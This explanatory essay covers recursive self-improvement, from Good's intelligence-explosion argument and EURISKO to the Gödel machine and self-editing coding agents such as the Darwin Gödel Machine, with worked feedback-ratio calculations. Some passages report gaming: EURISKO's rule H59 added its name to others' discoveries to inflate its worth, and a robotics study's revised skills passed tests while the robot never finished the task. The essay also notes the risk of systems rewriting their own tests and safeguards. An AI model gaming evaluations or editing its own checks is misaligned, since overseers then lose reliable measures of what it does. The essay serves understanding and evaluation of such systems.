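# Machines that change their own code or manage their own power, and what they show about self-improvement

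## What it means for a machine to upgrade itself

A self-improving machine changes part of itself, such as its program, learned parameters or body, and then does its work better. Working examples otherwise have little in common. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own source code and then takes a programming test to see whether the edit helped. A data centre that lowers its own electricity use when the local grid runs short only shifts or slows the work on its computers, without changing their programs.

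A machine amplifies itself only if one change makes the next change larger or easier. The coding agent and the data centre can both look like early signs of this, but neither description shows whether it happens. The coding agent works on the program that does the coding, so a better version might write a still better one. The data centre runs AI software and manages part of the power supply that the software needs, which seems to form a loop.

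### The parts of a system that can change

Most recent cases involve a language model, which is a neural network trained on text. It can write prose and code and direct software tools. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. A model is called frozen if its weights stay the same after training while the software around it changes.

That surrounding software, called the scaffold, is an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls it the harness. A model and its scaffold make an agent, which acts in several steps towards a goal. A coding agent, for instance, opens files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when the tests fail.

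Upgrading an AI agent can mean changing its model's weights or the scaffold around the model, and the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) sorts the field by this distinction. New weights alter the model itself, while a new scaffold changes what the model has to work with without making it more capable. Scaffold changes take far less computing power to try, which is why Zhang and colleagues kept their model frozen and left retraining to future work.

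The improver and the evaluator matter as much as the thing that changes. The improver is the procedure that proposes changes. The evaluator is the test, person or benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score) that determines whether to keep them.

With these parts in hand, three terms come apart:

- Self-modification means that a system changes its own program, parameters or body, whether or not it gets better. A program that renames its own variables has modified itself.
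- Self-improvement is a self-modification that raises measured performance at some task. An agent that writes itself a better file-editing tool, and then fixes more bugs, has improved itself.
- Recursive self-improvement also makes the system better at producing further improvements, round after round. The agent with the new tool would have to make better edits to itself than the old agent could.

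Zhang and colleagues reason that editing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that scores higher on coding tests should also be better at editing itself. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is an assumption, and fixing bugs in other people's software is a different job from redesigning an agent.

Writers outside the technical literature use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI models to their own development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. Some disagreements about whether it has begun are therefore about what the term means. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Will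 AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, says a mild form is years old, since programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Under the definition above, that would count only if each generation helped more than the last.

### Good's argument

Interest in recursive self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (quoted on organism.earth). Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention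 people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that The Decoder includes but some quotations leave out. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

The argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion need not follow if improvements become harder to find, or if the loop depends on something the machine cannot supply for itself, such as human judgement, computing power or data. A machine could design a better successor, and that successor could design a better one again, with each improvement smaller than the last. Whether an explosion followed would then depend on how fast the improvements shrank.

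### The feedback ratio

A single number captures this. Let the first gain be d, and suppose that each gain causes another one r times as large. Call r the feedback ratio. The gains are then d, rd, r²d and so on. To find their total S when r is below 1, multiply the whole series by r: this gives the same series without its first term, so S − rS = d, and

S = d / (1 − r).

Suppose a machine's first upgrade gains it 10 points on some test, and each later gain is r times the one before. At r = 0.5, the later gains are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20, so feedback doubles the original gain. At r = 1, the machine gains 10 points every round, and the total grows without limit at a steady rate. At r = 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31 and so on, and the total grows without limit at an increasing rate.

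| r | Total after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | 572.7 | none |

After three rounds, a process that will fizzle out (r = 0.9) and one that will run away (r = 1.1) are only six points apart. Ordinary measurement noise could hide that gap, so short experiments are poorly suited to distinguishing the two.

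The ratio r counts only the part of the later gain that the earlier gain caused. If a company doubles its computing budget between rounds and the second gain is larger, the extra gain is due to the budget and doesn't count. The ratio can also change from round to round. On a test scored out of 100, it must eventually fall because scores can't exceed 100.

The published quantity most similar to r is the reproduction number in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026). It works like the number epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, a small improvement in AI research ability grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it dies away. The number is χa/σ, where a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, integration and release, and σ is how quickly further progress gets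 harder. One of the paper's scenarios starts with a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, which gives 0.75. If χ rose to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the number would be 1.2. With the same AI model, the number can therefore be above or below 1, depending on how well the organisation around the model turns ideas into working successors.

These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The scenarios show that feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. In one of them, the number never reaches 1, but the system crosses Burtsev's marker for human-level AI after about 21 years, compared with 24 years without feedback.

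In this model, electricity and hardware limit how much of a capability anyone can run, but by themselves they do not change the reproduction number. That is a good reason for caution about the data centre. The power it frees up could still strengthen the loop indirectly if the extra computing shortened development cycles or made research more productive, but someone would have to show that this happened.

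Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure how close AI is to a related threshold, also 1, but for growth rates. They ask whether a 1% improvement in AI algorithms raises the pace of further discovery by more than 1%. By their rough calculation, self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI performance, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. This estimate relies on speed-ups that engineers reported and on guesses about how laboratories divide their spending, so I would not put much weight on the gap between the two figures. They also think the return has been rising, and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a more sceptical view, in which models become central to building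 their successors but friction in the process keeps progress closer to linear.

### Why a rising curve does not prove feedback

When a system tests changes to itself for a month, its score can climb every week without any feedback, even if the improver never changes. If the improver keeps proposing edits and the evaluator keeps the ones that help, gains will accumulate for as long as there are good edits left to find. The gains are self-amplifying only if earlier ones make later ones larger or easier to get. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) notes that many useful systems only accumulate gains.

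A self-improvement loop's best score can rise even when the system has not improved. Chen and colleagues work out what happens when a loop scores a starting system and 99 proposed replacements, none of them any better, and accepts each proposal that beats the current best score. Because the scores are noisy, the loop accepts about four changes on average, and the reported gain is roughly 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 2 points, the reported gain is about 5 points. On tasks that played no part in the selection, the expected gain is zero. Real loops will not match these figures exactly, since their errors tend to be correlated, but the calculation shows why a final test on unseen tasks matters.

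Accelerating gains don't prove that a system is getting better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues imagine two versions of a system, A and B, where any improver would gain 0.1 when working on A and 0.8 when working on B. In a run that moves from A to B, gains grow eightfold even if the improver's ability hasn't changed. Gains can also shrink as a system nears the top score on its test, even while its improver is getting better.

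To test whether a system's gains come from a better improver or from search alone, researchers run the system twice on the same budget, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver throughout. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison, and the version that could change its improver performed better. Researchers need the run with the fixed improver to estimate how much of the gain search alone would have produced.

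Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two runs soon diverge and their improvers end up working on different material. A stricter version, the swap test, gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compares what each produces. Chen and colleagues describe a swap test for a system named MetaRSI, in which the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is decent evidence that the updated improver is better, but it does not give a value for r. To show that such advantages keep growing, researchers would have to repeat the test over several rounds.

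Swap tests can also easily be inconclusive. Srikanth and colleagues had an agent whose code improved over seven accepted rewrites. They tested an intermediate version as the improver against the human-built agent that had held that role. After three runs each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and more runs would have cost too much. The agent had plainly become better at its research tasks, but the test left open whether it had become a better improver.

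Most published claims rest on weaker evidence than this. Among 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues found 26 that claim to have produced a better improver. Seven of those compared a changing improver with a fixed one, and only four ran a swap test on a matched budget. Without such a test, the claim may still be true, but the published result doesn't show whether the improvement came from feedback or search.

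### Four questions for every case

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves and by how much people remain involved. Classifying robots and power systems takes four questions rather than two, and the same four apply to all of them.

1. What changes? It may be the weights, the scaffold, a robot's body or a setting on a cooling pump. The answer limits what kind of gain is possible.

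2. Who checks the change? A weak evaluator will pass changes that do not help. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which revised skills kept passing their tests while the robot never once completed the task. The trouble is worse where a system can rewrite its own tests.

3. Does the change help make further changes? This is the question about r, and a higher score does not answer it. The best evidence is a comparison with a fixed improver, or a swap test.

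4. What stays fixed? In the Darwin Gödel Machine the model's weights never change, and neither does the rule that picks which version to modify next. People chose both, and any improvement that requires altering them is out of the machine's reach.

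## Early programs that edited their own rules

Programs have been able to change their own instructions since the 1940s. Most computers keep a program in the same memory as its data, so one instruction can write over another. IBM's SSEC, which the company demonstrated in January 1948, already had this ability, and programmers later used the trick to save memory and time. On IBM's System/360 computers, for example, a routine might need to open a file the first time it ran and never again:

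| Line | Before the first call | After the first call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing | Jump to line 4 |
| 2 | Change line 1 to "jump to line 4" | (unchanged) |
| 3 | Open the file | (unchanged) |
| 4 | Carry on with the work | (unchanged) |

On the first call, line 1 has no effect and line 2 overwrites it. Every later call jumps straight to line 4, which is slightly quicker than checking each time whether the file is open. The routine gets faster only once, through an instruction the programmer chose in advance, and it doesn't look for a better one or test whether the change helped. Linux still rewrites parts of its own code this way at startup to suit the processor it is running on.

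To go further, a program needs an improver and an evaluator. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to supply both.

### From AM to EURISKO

Lenat's doctoral project, finished in 1976, was a program called AM, for Automated Mathematician. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to the primes, the numbers with only two divisors.

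After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that its heuristics for sets did not suit number theory, which it had since moved on to. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share rose slightly. He wanted the next program, EURISKO, to find its own heuristics.

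Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how his program of that name could edit its own rules, called heuristics. The program stored each concept as a record with named slots. The record for an energy gun in a war game, for example, had slots for its type, the damage it did, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics were stored in the same way, with slots for the conditions under which they applied, the actions they took, and their worth. A heuristic for generalising concepts could therefore generalise other heuristics too.

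One cycle, which began with a heuristic labelled H12, went like this:

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record, so EURISKO added that task to its agenda.
2. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant, made up of several conditions joined by AND. A further heuristic replaced AND with OR, which produced a looser version of the rule.
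3. EURISKO tried the new version. It passed the quick test much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than before.
4. EURISKO deleted the new version and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another prohibited generalising the quick test at all.
5. Most of these prohibitions were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each one only some chance of taking effect and kept records of how it did. The ban on replacing AND with OR survived, as did a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

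This has the form of recursive self-improvement, because a failed edit led to a rule that made later edits less likely to fail. It is unclear how much the rule helped, since Lenat gives no success rate for edits before and after the rule.

Lenat's results in mathematics suggest that good new heuristics were rare. In about 500 hours, EURISKO evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was the kind of powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory that AM had lacked.

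Lenat also stored EURISKO's main control loop as editable records, hoping the program could improve it too. The program's edits to the loop always caused bugs. It sometimes sped up other parts of its code, for instance by replacing a slow equality test with a faster one, but most such substitutions were useless or harmful.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller. Players in its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament had a budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet of up to 100 ships, with about 50 choices for each ship. The designs largely determined who won the battles, so the contest was mainly a search through an enormous number of possible fleets.

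Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand and gave EURISKO a conventional fleet to start from. The program changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the new and old versions, and compared the winner with the loser to extract design rules for its next changes. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles over several weeks.

Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent sank 50 of EURISKO's ships in four rounds but had only one of its own left. The fleet won the national championship in July 1981, although Lenat had never played the game before.

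Much of this success came from loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. Lenat acknowledged that most of what the program found was about the fine print of the game and had little to do with naval warfare.

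Each morning Lenat went through EURISKO's overnight results, removed heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the tournament win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and thought that neither could have won alone. The split is his own impression, but because he did part of the evaluation himself, the tournament did not test what the program could do unaided.

The second tournament shows more about feedback. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that this would have been too little time for EURISKO to find a winning design in the first year. But by 1982 the program had general heuristics from the 1981 tournament, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones. These still worked under the new rules, and EURISKO won again. The organisers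 told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

Earlier gains seem to have made a later one easier here. But by 1982 Lenat also knew the game better and already had a working simulator, and he did not run EURISKO without its 1981 heuristics for comparison. He came closer to a proper test in a simulation of biological evolution, where the program worked out heuristics about which traits should change together. The simulated animals hardly improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly when the heuristics guided the mutations. Lenat gives no figures for the difference, and the comparison does not show whether good heuristics helped EURISKO find better ones.

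### The rule that took credit for other rules' work

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO generated, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not see why it was so useful. He monitored it and found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO raised the worth of heuristics that made discoveries, so H59's worth climbed although it had discovered nothing.

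This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could have changed any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually moved a small part of the program to a protected level that the rest could not modify, which made it safer for EURISKO to edit its own rules.

### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat came to think AM's early success had been something of a fluke. AM was written in Lisp, a programming language closely tied to mathematics, and defined each concept by a short piece of Lisp code. The code for "set of sets" checked that an object was a set and that each of its members was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", the result defined another sensible concept. AM was in effect exploring short Lisp programs, a large share of which happen to define useful mathematics.

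As AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page, and small edits to code that long rarely produce anything meaningful. AM's successes therefore made later ones harder to get, which lowers the feedback ratio.

Heuristics were even harder to edit successfully. When Lenat first applied heuristics to one another, many had conditions or actions more than a page long, and the edits almost always produced useless rules. He spent years breaking them up into smaller, more specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple edits began to produce good heuristics. To keep the pieces small, EURISKO had to keep inventing new slots, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

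Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that the way a program represents its ideas is crucial to what it can discover. They also asked where the meaning of those discoveries lies, since a person had to read the Lisp code as mathematics.

Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who rebuilt parts of both programs, argues in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can build further concepts from its new ones. His example is the AM rule that led to numbers. The rule replaced every object in a list with the same token, so all lists of the same length became identical, and Lenat named the results "Numbers". The rule could recognise only a few simple relationships between lists, and its output had no structure for it to work on again. AM used the rule only once, although it had produced the program's most important discovery.

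These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Lenat conceded that his argument was circular, since he had drawn his criteria for a suitable subject from the same successes and failures he used them to explain. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were obscure, though its performance was impressive. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote in 1987 that AM succeeded as a program but failed as a method, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to establish why it worked and why it stopped.

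### The Gödel machine

EURISKO kept changes that seemed to work. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter standard, under which a program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves inspired it.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a set of axioms, the statements that its proofs may take for granted. The axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well it is doing. A proof searcher, which is also part of the code, generates candidate programs together with candidate proofs about them. Let p be the current program and p′ a possible replacement. The machine switches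 as soon as it has a proof that

expected utility of switching to p′ now > expected utility of continuing to run p.

The right-hand side includes the value of searching for longer, because p contains the proof searcher. Suppose p would earn 100 points if it never changed again, and p′ would earn 104. Proving that p′ would earn more than an unchanged p does not justify the switch. If further search would probably find a better program, and continuing is worth 106 points after accounting for the resources the search uses, the machine should wait.

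Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem follows from this condition. A program that accepts any small gain can get stuck with a design that every available change would make worse, even though a much better design exists. A Gödel machine avoids this because, before switching, it must prove that looking for alternatives is not worth more than switching. Each rewrite is therefore the best choice available according to the machine's axioms and utility function. Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, that this holds even for a rewrite that removes the proof searcher.

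The theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine makes. It does not guarantee that the machine will ever find one, or that one rewrite will make the next larger or easier, so it gives no value for the feedback ratio. Schmidhuber shows that the search is efficient in the long run, but that result does not limit how long the first useful proof might take. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. If they describe the hardware or the environment incorrectly, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful change. A badly chosen utility function would bring back the problem of H59. If utility were simply the number in a rule's worth slot, the machine could prove that raising the number was useful.

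A program that must prove a rewrite useful before adopting it will also miss some good ones. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a particular rewrite is useful may be one of them. Schmidhuber argues in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. This is a fair point about proofs, but people often adopt a change because it worked when they tried it.

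Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. For most practical tasks, no one can write axioms that describe the environment well enough. To prove that a new editing tool will help a coding agent, for instance, the machine would need a formal description of the software it will have to fix and the effects of its own edits. Even with suitable axioms, the search for a proof can become too large to manage. Johnson describes this difficulty in early attempts to make computers plan by logic, where doubling the axioms squared the number of combinations to consider, so a thousand possibilities became a million. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proof with a test.

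## Coding agents that rewrite their own program

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one simple coding agent, which edits its own code to produce new agents that can do the same. Zhang and colleagues gave this first agent only two tools. One ran commands in a terminal. The other could only display or overwrite whole files, so the agent had to rewrite an entire file to change a single line.

Zhang and colleagues scored the agents on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and the report, often has to edit several files, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it has not seen. SWE-bench Verified is a subset from which human reviewers had removed the unsolvable tasks. Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages, and most exercises need changes to only one file.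 Zhang and colleagues think that SWE-bench tasks were probably in language models' training data, and that this is less likely for Polyglot.

### One round of self-editing

The machine keeps its agents in an archive, which at first holds only the starting agent. On SWE-bench, a round goes like this:

1. The machine picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores have a better chance, and so do agents with few working children.
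2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's attempted solution and the hidden tests. It describes one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own Python code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140.
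5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive with its score, even if it does worse than its parent.

Because o1 receives the hidden tests, answers could have leaked into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

The choice of parent follows a formula. Let α be the share of tasks an agent has solved, and n the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

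w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises steeply as the score approaches and passes 50%. The second halves the weight after one working child and cuts it to a fifth after four. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
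|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but the machine has already built on it four times, so B is the most likely parent. Even C has a reasonable chance of being chosen.

### What the agents changed, and how much it helped

Zhang and colleagues ran the machine for 80 rounds, with one new agent per round. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. At the time, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced was OpenHands, which people had designed by hand. It solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks.

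The edits were the kind a human developer would have made. One agent gave its file tool an option to display only certain lines. A descendant then swapped the command that overwrote whole files for one that replaces a given passage of text and makes no change if the passage occurs more than once. Many later agents descend from this one. Another edit made the agent check its work before finishing. If it had changed nothing, or only test files, it started again, up to a limit of three attempts. Other versions produced several solutions and had a language model pick the best.

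Some of these changes could plausibly also help an agent edit its own code, because an agent that can replace one passage is less likely to damage the rest of a file. Several agents tried to add finer-grained editing, but their scores differed widely depending on how they did it.

During its run, the machine used only a sample of the Polyglot exercises, and its score on 50 of them rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24.0 points. On the full benchmark, the same best agent scored 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points. Some of that drop is to be expected, because picking the best agent by its score on a small set of tasks can inflate that score. The SWE-bench figure is based on 200 tasks, but they all come from three projects, Django, Sphinx and Astropy.

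To find out whether the edits suited only one model, Zhang and colleagues put other models into the starting agent and the best agent:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used to test agents in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
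| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The paper concludes that the improvements carry over between models. The evidence is convincing for SWE-bench but not for Polyglot, where the gain with either Claude model is about three exercises out of 225. The Polyglot edits may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

The agents also did better than the starting agent on the benchmark they had not trained on. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The best Polyglot agent showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

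These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) gave the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It solved 64.0% of their SWE-bench Verified tasks before making any changes to its own code. They used a different selection of tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but switching to a newer model seems to have improved this agent more than 80 rounds of rewriting its own code did.

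### How much of the gain came from feedback

Zhang and colleagues ran the machine again with the improver held fixed, so the starting agent made every edit, even to agents much better than itself. In another run they removed the archive, so the machine always built on its latest working version. They also tried keeping the archive but always choosing the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Run | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
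|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Improver held fixed | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Highest scorer always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | |

With a fixed improver, search alone gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full machine. On Polyglot it gained 14 points, compared with 24. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the improver to change. The differences, 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, are the best available estimate of what the changing improver added.

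The last column of the table is closer to a direct measure of editing skill. About 41 of the 80 children could still edit code in the full machine, compared with 26 with the fixed improver. This suggests that the later agents had become better at editing agents, although the two improvers were soon working on different code.

The formula for the feedback ratio gives a rough estimate of the effect's strength. If the fixed run's 19-point gain on SWE-bench is what search alone produces, and each gain leads to another r times as large, then the full machine's gain is 19 / (1 − r) = 30 points, so r is about 0.37. The Polyglot figures give about 0.42.

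Both values are rough estimates. The gap on Polyglot is only five tasks, and r would be 0.25 if the fixed improver had solved two more. The calculation also assumes that r stayed constant and that 80 rounds were enough for the feedback to have its full effect. If 80 rounds were too few, the true value is higher.

The full SWE-bench run also cost more, at about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the run with the fixed improver and the run without an archive. This is partly because better agents tend to cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra cost is worthwhile because the alternatives stagnate, and the fixed improver's gains did taper off early. But nobody has shown what it would have achieved with another $12,000. The evidence supports some feedback, though probably well short of the r = 1 needed to keep gains from slowing.

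Removing the archive did far more harm than keeping the improver fixed. Without the archive, the machine gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. A bad edit became the starting point for the next one, and the damaged agent had to repair itself. Feedback can therefore amplify losses as well as gains. An archive lets the machine return to an earlier version.

### Why good agents can have poor descendants

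An archive also preserves agents that look unpromising. In the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, edits in rounds 4 and 56 lowered the score, but later edits along the same line produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. A machine that always built on the highest scorer would never have built on either of those lower-scoring agents. As the table shows, that policy did little better than holding the improver fixed.

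Wenyi Wang and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology built their Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) to address this problem. They found that an agent's score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. For example, an agent might score well because of a complicated workaround that makes its code hard to extend, while a lower-scoring agent has a simple tool that later versions can build on.

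Their machine judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the name of the measure as clade-level metaproductivity. To estimate it, take every task that the agent and its descendants have attempted so far. Let S be the number of successes and F the number of failures. The estimate is

M = S / (S + F).

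Suppose agents X and Y have two children each, and every agent has attempted 50 tasks:

| | Agent itself | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 solved | 12 solved | 15 solved | 57 of 150 (38%) |
| Y | 20 solved | 28 solved | 33 solved | 81 of 150 (54%) |

X has the better score, but Y has the better descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to build on Y.

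*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine chooses which agent to build on. For each agent, the machine draws a random number from a beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1, with parameters κ(1 + S) and κ(1 + F). It then builds on the agent with the highest draw. It doesn't simply take the agent with the highest M, because a clade with few results might have been lucky or unlucky. If a clade has attempted many tasks, its draws fall close to M. If it has attempted only a few, they scatter widely, so the machine sometimes picks a new branch and tests it further. The constant κ sets how wide the scatter is.

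The Huxley-Gödel Machine also reduces the amount of testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine puts each new agent through a fixed series of stages, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after every task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It creates a new agent only when N^α is at least the number of agents it already has, where N is the number of task attempts so far and α is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the score in the earlier formula. With α = 0.6, 800 attempts would allow about 55 agents.

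*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also cites a theorem by Wang and colleagues. Under certain assumptions, a machine with access to the true value of this measure for every agent could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. A real machine has only estimates, and it has to produce some descendants before it can evaluate their ancestor.

The new measure seems to have saved time more than it raised scores. When Ren and colleagues ran both machines with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the Huxley-Gödel Machine averaged 88.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%, a difference of one task in 60. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed only about 16 hours, compared with about 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

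A high M is not enough to show that an agent is good at improving code. Each agent edits its own program, so its descendants may do well because it edits skilfully or because any editor would find its code easy to improve. To tell which, researchers would need a swap test, in which different agents edit the same code.

### Learning from more than one failure

Both of these machines base each edit on one agent's failed attempt at one task. By then the archive holds hundreds of other attempts, but the machines use those only to rank the agents. Two systems from 2026 use these other attempts to decide what to edit.

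The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but when it picks an agent's next test, it favours tasks that some agent has already failed. As a result, agents from different branches more often attempt the same tasks. The machine also adds two kinds of edit. In one, an agent compares its attempts at two tasks and looks for a weakness common to both. In the other, an agent studies how an agent from another branch handled a task that it failed itself, and adapts whatever seems to have helped without copying the other agent's code.

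Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model, in which a scaffold has many parts and a task succeeds only if all the parts it needs are working. Suppose one task needs parts 1 to 5 and another needs parts 4 to 8. An agent fails both because part 5 is faulty. From the first failure alone, any of five parts could be the cause, so a random guess is right one time in five. If both failures have the same cause, the faulty part must be 4 or 5, and a random guess is right half the time.

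That depends on the failures having a common cause. If part 1 caused the first failure and part 8 caused the second, the comparison would lead the agent to two parts that work. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes that the evidence is sound, and they chose the size of the advantage in their simulations. The theory therefore explains why comparisons could help, but only experiments can show how often they do.

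In the same model, a score can accelerate even if the improver never gets better, so an accelerating score does not by itself show feedback. If d of L parts are faulty and a task needs k parts, the chance of success is ((L − d) / L)^k. With 100 parts and tasks that need three of them, reducing the faulty parts from 30 to 20 raises the score from 34% to 51%. Repairing ten more raises it to 73%, and repairing the last ten raises it to 100%. Each step repairs the same number of parts, but the gains grow from 17 points to 22 and then 27.

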